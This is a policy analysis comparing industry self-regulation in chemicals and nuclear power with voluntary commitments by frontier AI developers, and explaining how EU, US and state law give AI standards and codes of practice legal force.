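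Certification has a better record with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013 and judged two studies the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Certifying a management system may therefore work in some cases, but the chemical industry's experience is a reason not to assume it will.

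### Customers and governments as buyers

A buyer can demand a certificate or a test result before signing a contract, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year from customers who insist on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If getting and keeping the certificate costs $5 million, the developer will pay for it. If the same customers wanted a safeguard that delayed every new model and cost $800 million in other sales, the developer would do better to lose those customers. Buyers can therefore use contracts to enforce cheap requirements, but generally not expensive ones unless the buyers who care make up most of the market.

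Buyers also protect themselves first, so few will pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Their purchasing staff may look at a certificate only when they sign the contract, even though the developer may replace the model several times before the contract ends.

A government is better placed to ask for protection on the public's behalf, because it represents the people who would be harmed. It can put the same safety terms in thousands of contracts without passing a law. But only a few companies make the strongest models, so a defence ministry that thinks it needs one can't credibly threaten to buy none.

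### How the nuclear industry policed itself

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail.

INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing the report. They watched staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, start up and shut down the real plant. INPO discouraged checklists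 because it wanted inspectors to judge how well a plant was run.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it there, and a 5 meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated those sites in front of everyone at dinner. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to close plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems.

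Low grades also meant higher insurance premiums, because the companies' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged less for plants with top grades. It required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had arranged equivalent oversight. No company had ever tried to leave INPO, but the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling the cover of one that did.

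INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could order a plant to close. INPO itself had no legal authority, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) noted, but it notified the NRC when it found serious problems.

The case that made INPO's reputation shows how much it relied on this. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the response, so it kept returning and writing letters. These concerns eventually prompted the regulator to order the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart it. Peer pressure had removed several top executives by 1988, but it took more than three years and a government order.

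The nuclear industry's safety record improved a great deal. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and according to the commission, "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every company belonged, leaving no non-members to compare, and government regulation was changing too. This makes the favourable evidence on INPO weaker than the unfavourable evidence on Responsible Care.

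INPO also kept its grades secret from the public. It told GAO that publicity would make companies defensive and less willing to admit problems. This is plausible, but secrecy had drawbacks. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In the early 1980s the regulator also cut one kind of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. It kept thousands of other inspections, but a private inspector can gradually replace a public one without anyone deciding that it should.

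Voluntary schemes without a strong regulator have sometimes failed badly. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. After the banks misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". That same year a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. The National Commission notes that power companies had been managing such waste under a voluntary plan after political opposition blocked regulation.

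### Could AI developers copy INPO?

Frontier AI has some of what made INPO work. A handful of companies matter most, their chief executives know each other, and a disaster at one would hurt them all.

James Ellis of INPO has listed reasons why other industries would struggle to imitate it. Nuclear companies had one accident that changed the whole industry. They mostly served separate regions, so they competed little. They also used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. AI developers differ on every point. An engineer on loan from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's next model for six weeks could learn a great deal about it, much of it commercially valuable. Inspectors could come from universities or testing organisations instead, but they might know less about how frontier models are built. INPO paid industry salaries to avoid that problem, and its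 2010 budget was $99 million.

The nuclear industry's insurance would be even harder for AI companies to copy. The nuclear companies' joint insurer covers damage to their own plants, so a safer plant directly reduces the insurer's claims. If an AI company's model helped someone make a weapon, nearly all the harm would fall on others, not on the company's own data centres.

An ordinary insurance policy might give a developer little reason to adopt a safeguard. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that uses up the whole amount. The expected claim is $5 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer $2.5 million a year, so it can't offer a bigger discount than that. If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, the developer won't buy it just to get the discount. But if the disaster would do $100 billion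 of damage, the safeguard prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year, 25 times its cost. The discount reflects almost none of that because the policy covers only the first $500 million of damage.

Insurers can still help with smaller and more frequent losses, such as when an AI agent sends money to the wrong account. They see claims from many companies and can work out which precautions reduce claims. They can also refuse cover, which is a stronger threat than a higher premium, but only if the developer needs insurance. A large developer can bear its own losses unless a law, an investor or a customer requires a policy.

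### How AI companies scored on their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far of whether companies have kept an AI pledge. It covers the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, including the first seven, which signed in July 2023.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own wording. A company got a point for each question if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the action described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers. The whole team then discussed the rest.

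The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The order of the top four means little, because each point is worth 3.3 percentage points and the scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for these factors to explain.

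| Area or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92.2% on average |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Reporting what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
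| Testing for every risk the pledge names | 2 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company |

Companies did best where the pledge matched their commercial interests. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but even OpenAI got no credit for reporting limitations. The high score for marking AI-generated content may partly reflect a shared technical standard, Content Credentials, which many of the companies follow. Six of the eight companies that make image or audio models help run the coalition behind it.

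Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes reports on how to carry out such commitments. But its members also needed a record of safety work to join, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories, who include all six members, were already doing more of what they pledged. Because the Forum seems to have attracted more careful companies, and the chemical industry's association attracted dirtier ones, simply comparing members with non-members reveals little about what membership changed in either case.

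### What a score based on public documents misses

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing about it would score zero for testing, while one that ran a weaker programme and described it well online could score a point.

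The problem is clearest for weight security, which got the worst score even though nearly all the safety policies that METR compared include it. Some companies probably had better security than they were willing to describe, because a detailed description could help a thief. But that can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

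The scoring is also inconsistent about promises that barely apply to a company. A company that makes no image or audio models automatically gets all four points for marking their output, which are worth 13.3%, as much as Apple's entire score. But a company that hardly develops models can get zero for not describing how it protects model weights. This raises the average for the highest-scoring area and lowers it for the lowest-scoring one.

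A company can get credit for one good action while doing something else that undermines it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave such credit deliberately, because the pledge never defined what protecting children required. They conclude that future commitments should define what evidence would count as success, and suggest that companies report their progress six months after signing.

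METR's newer comparison also relies on published documents. It can show that a policy contains conditions for halting development, but not whether the company would stop. This limit is clearer in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual score with 100 questions, because the index is meant to measure transparency itself.

Public scores are still useful. Journalists can use them without understanding the technology, and a company with a low score may improve just to avoid more bad press. But it may improve its documents before its safety practices, because that is cheaper.

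None of these scorecards can show whether a pledge changed anything. Researchers could measure the effect of Responsible Care because US law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. This gave them data from before it began and from companies that never joined. AI has no comparable record. Compulsory reports of serious incidents, with common definitions, would be a start, though they would miss near-disasters that nobody noticed.

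### The developers who never join

Nash points out that trade associations' environmental codes also have free riders, because non-members share many of the collective benefits, such as those from lobbying. In the 1990 sample of chemical producers, about 130 firms belonged to Responsible Care, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. INPO, by contrast, included every nuclear power company in the country.

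Non-members weaken a standard against AI misuse more than one against pollution. If two-thirds of chemical plants halve their emissions, total emissions fall by about a third even if the other plants do nothing. But suppose five of six AI developers build models that refuse 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and the sixth builds an equally capable model that refuses none. A determined attacker will use the sixth, and the other companies' safeguards will achieve very little.

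Safeguards at five companies achieve more if a sixth company without them is behind. If its models are a year less capable, the safeguards delay an attacker by about a year, which governments could use to prepare. Whether any developer near the frontier stays out therefore matters more than how many join. Some stay out today. Meta could refuse to take part in the planned standards authority, and no American pledge binds the Chinese developers of the strongest downloadable models.

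Pressure from peers and public scores works poorly on companies that have promised nothing. They can't be accused of breaking their word, and Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. Buyers and insurers can influence some of the companies that haven't signed, because they can set the same conditions for everyone who wants a contract or a policy.

### What separated success from failure

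Andrew King, one of the researchers who tested Responsible Care, says effective programmes tend to face outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Evidence from the two older industries suggests slightly more conditions than these.

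| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check performance as well as paperwork | No, even after 2005 | Yes, by peers and the regulator | Partly; auditors are due by year-end, but their criteria are unsettled |
| Failing costs more than complying | Rarely | Yes, in premiums, jobs and shutdowns | Not reliably |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, but separately from the code | Yes, and INPO reports serious problems to it | Only in an improvised way in the US |
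| The companies that matter all belong | No | Yes | No |
| Members compete little | No | Yes | No |

Two industries are too few to show which of these conditions are essential. INPO had all of them, so it might have succeeded with fewer. Outside certification alone looks insufficient, because the chemical industry tried it and saw no clear improvement. King and Lenox think "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties may be necessary, and INPO's history is consistent with that.

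AI has some of the conditions that make companies follow a voluntary standard. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could get a model withdrawn when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But companies couldn't have avoided the controls by following a standard, because no standard specified what would trigger them. The threat of government action gives companies more reason to comply when they know in advance what they have to do.

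Under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, a committee of each company's board reviews the auditor's findings. INPO also had to persuade a plant's managers, but it could go to the regulator if it failed. AI auditors have no similar right, a weakness the companies could fix themselves. The contracts they are now signing could let auditors report a serious, uncorrected danger to CAISI, and a company that refused to include this right would at least have to explain why.

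## How European law gives standards legal force

Under European Union law, a company that follows certain standards receives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it has met the parts of the law those standards cover unless they can show otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but this presumption gives companies a legal reason to follow them.

The method dates from 1985, when the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. It has five steps:

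1. A law sets the essential requirements in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively.
2. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write standards, and lists the legal requirements they should cover.
3. A committee writes them. For AI this is JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
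5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The presumption starts with this citation.

The citation gives the standard's number and title but not its text, which standards bodies sell.

### Two ways to comply

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because it affects people's access to work. Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm that sells such software will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system, among other duties. Before selling the software, the firm will have to check that it complies and sign a declaration accepting responsibility for its compliance. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

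| Stage | With a cited standard | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | The firm follows the clauses that match each legal requirement | The firm interprets the law and designs or borrows a method |
| Building the file | Records show that it followed the clauses | Records show what it did and why that satisfies the law |
| Facing an investigation | The authority has to disprove compliance | The firm has to demonstrate compliance |

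A cited standard on human oversight might require that recruiters can see the main reasons for a ranking and override it. A firm that followed the standard would show the authority its design and test records. If the authority believed that recruiters accepted every ranking without thinking, it would need evidence that the software did not comply with the law despite following the standard. Without a cited standard, the firm would have to explain why its override button was enough to comply. The European Commission describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

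Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements, and the presumption covers only the matched requirements. A firm that follows a standard on record-keeping still has to prove that its data is suitable.

For some products, applying standards also saves a company the cost of an outside assessment. A company that sells biometric identification systems can assess itself only if it has fully applied cited standards or an official substitute for them. Otherwise it has to hire a "notified body", an assessor that a national government has approved. Some laws on products such as toys also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if the standards also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, and no such set of standards exists yet.

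### What EN 18286 covers

The first standard to gain this status under the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The presumption took effect on October 14, 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation five days later, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the standard was the first. The other standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on October 21, 2026.

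EN 18286 supports the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. That duty includes written procedures for designing and testing systems, managing data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The standard applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects on which the Commission asked for standards. The other nine are risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The hiring firm could rely on EN 18286 to show that it has a proper procedure for testing its software, but it would get no presumption that the software ranks people accurately or that its training data is free of harmful bias.

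Even for quality management, the presumption of conformity may not hold. Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies the presumption to the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The duty to have a quality management system is in the following section, which Article 40 doesn't mention. The Commission requested and cited EN 18286 for that duty anyway, and the Act's 2026 amendments refer to a presumption that covers both sections. Legislators evidently meant to include quality management, but a court that read Article 40 literally might rule that the presumption doesn't cover it.

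The question has little practical effect for now, since the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. In the meantime, companies can build a system around EN 18286, though they don't yet know what most of the other standards will require of that system.

### How late standards moved the law

The rules for systems such as hiring software were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the supporting standards, then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

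The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules for hiring software and other uses listed in the Act by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original rules would have applied to hiring software.

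The EU also postponed the rules because official guidance was late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would raise companies' costs too much. Their concern was reasonable, because a small firm can't easily work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means for its product. But job applicants will have to wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already enacted.

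The postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because companies that dislike a European rule now know that a slow standards committee can help to delay it. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have made this worse by starting the high-risk rules only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so further delay on the committee won't automatically postpone the rules again, though companies could still ask for another amendment.

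The delay will also let more systems avoid the rules even after the rules take effect. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the new deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 would qualify, but under the old dates it would have needed to comply from its first sale. The exemption may be short for software that changes every few months, but it could last years for a medical device.

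The remaining timetable is tight. The Commission needed about three months to cite EN 18286 after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If the two bodies finish the other standards by the end of 2026, as they hope, and each review also takes about three months, citations would follow around early April 2027. Companies would then have eight months to adapt. The amendments also require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, which adds to the committees' work.

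### The Commission's fallback

If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows them gets the same presumption as with a cited standard. The conditions appear in the European Commission's *Article 41*, an online copy of that part of the Act. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

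- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standard is late;
- it does too little to address concerns about fundamental rights;
- it doesn't comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard on the same requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and member state representatives vote on the text.

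JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, which satisfies the condition about lateness. The other condition is harder to judge, because the standards bodies keep promising to finish soon and the Act doesn't define a reasonable period. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which companies can use but which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

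Common specifications put more pressure on companies than standards do, because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution and show that it is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification. This requirement protects the standards bodies' role even after they have failed to produce a standard, and it gives the Commission little reason to build expertise in writing specifications it may soon have to withdraw.

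This fallback isn't currently available for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The Act allows common specifications for these models only after a request for standards has failed, and by October 2026 the Commission had not made such a request.

### A code for frontier models

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one Google and Thomas proposed for an American regulator.

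The Code has less legal force than a cited standard. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties, and the Commission has judged it adequate for this purpose, but it creates no presumption of conformity. Providers that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signing still has practical value because the Commission mostly checks whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers can expect more questions.

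The Commission once had the power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. After a complaint that the Commission should consider using this power, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 that also covered possible conflicts between the Code and the Commission's guidelines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In July the Digital Omnibus removed the power, and with it a direct way to turn the Code into a general rule. Legislators considered formal approval unnecessary for codes with such limited legal effect.

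### How companies and campaigners fought over it

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, but thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led it. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final version. The final version was due by May 2, 2025, and came out about ten weeks late.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else and had their own workshops. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested when a draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code requires companies to consider such risks when they look for systemic risks, but it doesn't include discrimination in the short list of risks that every company must assess in full.

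Companies also objected to the Code. Meta refused to sign it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first signatories, in summer 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Unlike a company that stays out of the American pledges, Meta still has the same duties as the signatories. It loses only a convenient way to show that it has fulfilled them.

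### What the Code took from company policies

The safety chapter's basic structure comes from the frontier safety policies companies had already written. Each signatory writes a framework, sets risk tiers based largely on what a model can do, tests the model, and matches safeguards to the result. The Code lets each company choose its own tiers, so companies can still judge the same test result differently.

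The Code is stricter about which risks to assess. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Company policies mostly agreed on the first two. Few mentioned loss of control, even in METR's count five months after the Code came out. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the main risks in its policy, saying it would handle it through other rules. As a signatory, it must assess manipulation as a systemic risk again.

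It is also stricter about the decision to proceed. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. A third of the twelve companies that METR compared had set no conditions for halting development. But each company judges its own risks, so a developer that wants to continue can set a high limit for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge that limit, which nobody outside the company could do under a purely voluntary policy.

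Outside testing used to be largely up to the company. In its April 2025 policy, for example, OpenAI promised outside testing when it thought a release warranted deeper testing and good testers were available. The Code requires independent evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while good evaluators are so scarce, though a company has to begin its search early to use it.

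The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to divide four tasks among a company's staff and management: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. Anthropic's policy already named an officer responsible for scaling and gave its board a role, but the Code is more detailed, and naming an officer wouldn't satisfy it if the officer lacked the resources to do the job.

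This voluntary commitment is starting to receive the kind of official interpretation usually given to laws. The report on it analyses the Code's words, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would interpret a statute. It also turns the text into a detailed checklist, because the drafters left the division of tasks unclear.

The Code requires less **public disclosure** than the Seoul pledge, whose signatories promised to publish their policies. Signatories of the Code give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Regulators should therefore learn more than they did from the policies published under the pledge, but the public may learn less unless another law or a company's own promise requires publication.

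The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which most company policies lacked. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death.

### What changed in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them. The AI Office also said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported.

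The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine requires a breach of the Act or a failure to cooperate with the Commission, so breaking a promise in the Code isn't enough by itself. But a signatory that skips a promised test loses its simplest evidence of compliance, and would have to show in another way that it had assessed the risk.

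Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This delay exempts few of the strongest models for long, because developers replace them quickly.

The Code is therefore backed by a regulator that can punish the underlying failure, which Responsible Care and the American pledges lacked. How much this matters will depend on the AI Office's staff. An official who can't tell a thorough biology test from a weak one can do little more than check that the company filed a report. Legislators seem to have recognized this problem, since the Digital Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise.

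### Who decides questions of rights?

Europe's method was easier to defend when standards mostly covered matters like the strength of a toy's seams. JTC 21 may also have to choose between measures of fairness, such as equal error rates and equal selection rates. If the Commission cites a bias standard that tests only error rates, authorities would have to presume that any hiring system passing the test meets the legal requirement. A private committee would already have chosen error rates, even if an applicant thought selection rates mattered more.

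The EU's Court of Justice has twice considered the legal status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed the stone supplied for the foundations, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard based on a European harmonised one, so an Irish court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard.

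The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. It emphasised that the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work and decides whether to publish the reference. But it held that the presumption in the product law did not determine whether the stone was good enough under national rules on the sale of goods. By the same reasoning, a company that followed an AI standard might satisfy the regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

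*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) concerned the paywall on harmonised standards. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions, holding that people need access to harmonised standards to know their rights and duties, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

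The ruling requires the Commission to disclose cited standards on request, but it did not decide whether copyright can protect them, and standards bodies still sell them. The German body DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Ten documents at that price would cost about €1,500, a small expense for a technology company but one that could easily deter a rejected job applicant.

The Commission holds that the ruling doesn't extend to drafts. That is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it means people have a right to see a standard only after the committee has made its choices. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, if they know about it and can follow the technical language.

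The Commission answers the legitimacy objection mainly by pointing out that it decides what to request and that no standard gains legal effect without its approval. Its own experts review AI standards, whereas it has often relied on outside consultants to review standards for other products. The experts use an agreed checklist, which covers, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman accepted that this process amounts to a meaningful review.

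The checklist was not designed for AI, and parts of it fit AI standards badly. One criterion is that a standard should regulate the product, not the company's competence or resources, but a quality management standard such as EN 18286 is almost entirely about the company. An official reviewing a bias standard also needs to ask whether its measure of fairness is the right one, which is harder to put on a checklist than whether a test is reproducible.

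Parliament or a member state can formally object after the Commission cites a standard. The Commission itself then decides whether to keep, limit or withdraw the citation. Companies and citizens can sometimes go to court, but judges are better placed to check whether the Commission followed the law than whether a standards committee chose the best error rate.

The Commission's final say is also weaker under time pressure. If it receives a mediocre bias standard in the middle of 2027, it can reject the standard and leave thousands of firms without a presumption of conformity months before the rules apply. It can write its own specification, which needs staff and a vote by the member states. Or it can cite the standard and ask for a better version later. The third choice would cause the least immediate trouble, and an official could make it in good faith. To avoid citing a mediocre standard,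 the Commission could decide the most disputed questions about rights itself, in public guidance, before JTC 21 finishes the technical work.

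## How industry standards enter law in the United States and China

In the United States, private bodies write most standards on their own initiative, and the government takes part mainly as a convenor and one interested party among many, as Kerry (2024) describes in *Small Yards, Big Tents*. Agencies, state legislatures and judges then decide separately how much legal weight to give a standard. Unlike the European Commission, no American authority both requests AI standards and gives them legal effect. In China, the state directs standard setting from the start.

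### Incorporation by reference

A federal agency can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The standard then has the same force as if the regulation contained its full text.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. An agency may refuse if a standard conflicts with the law or is impractical, but it must explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, sets conditions for voluntary consensus bodies much like those in the 2004 antitrust law. These conditions probably exclude an invitation-only group like the Frontier Model Forum. Agencies may still use such a group's work, but they don't have to prefer it.

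In 2013, the legal scholar Emily Bremer put the number of standards incorporated into federal regulations at nearly 9,500. They cover things like boilers and pipelines. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so agencies have had little to incorporate an AI standard into.

If that changes, the law could end up requiring outdated AI tests, because an agency incorporates a particular edition of a standard, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends its regulation. Suppose an agency adopts a 2027 test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and the standards body replaces the questions in 2028 because they have leaked online. The law would still require the 2027 questions. The agency could avoid this by incorporating only the test method, without the questions.

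People also have to pay to read many of the standards that bind them. Federal law requires an incorporated standard to be "reasonably available", but a copy for sale can satisfy that. Public.Resource.Org, one of the groups that won the European case on access to standards, has also litigated this in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the group could post incorporated standards online for free because its non-commercial copying was fair use. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. Standards bodies do rely on sales to fund their work, but someone who can be fined for breaking a rule should be able to read it for free. Kerry suggests that the bodies offer read-only access on their websites to standards of public interest, including many on AI.

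Government may also play a larger part in frontier AI standards than in boiler standards. The US standards strategy gives it a leading role on national security, and Kerry worries that a broad reading of this exception would erode the voluntary consensus system. But the exception seems justified for tests of biological or nuclear risk, since the government has the relevant classified knowledge.

### State laws for frontier developers

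California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

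This is a duty to explain, and it doesn't require a developer to follow any standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The California Governor's Office (2025) summary refers to how a company "has incorporated" standards, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. A developer could apparently write that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001, found it of little use against catastrophic risk, and adopted none of it.

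The clause has more force when a developer commits to a standard, because SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose one company writes in its framework that it will keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and another writes that it "considers relevant standards where appropriate". If both let their certificates lapse, only the first has broken the law. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, although SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about them.

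The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A company can drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised that version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced the original text with one close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements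 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

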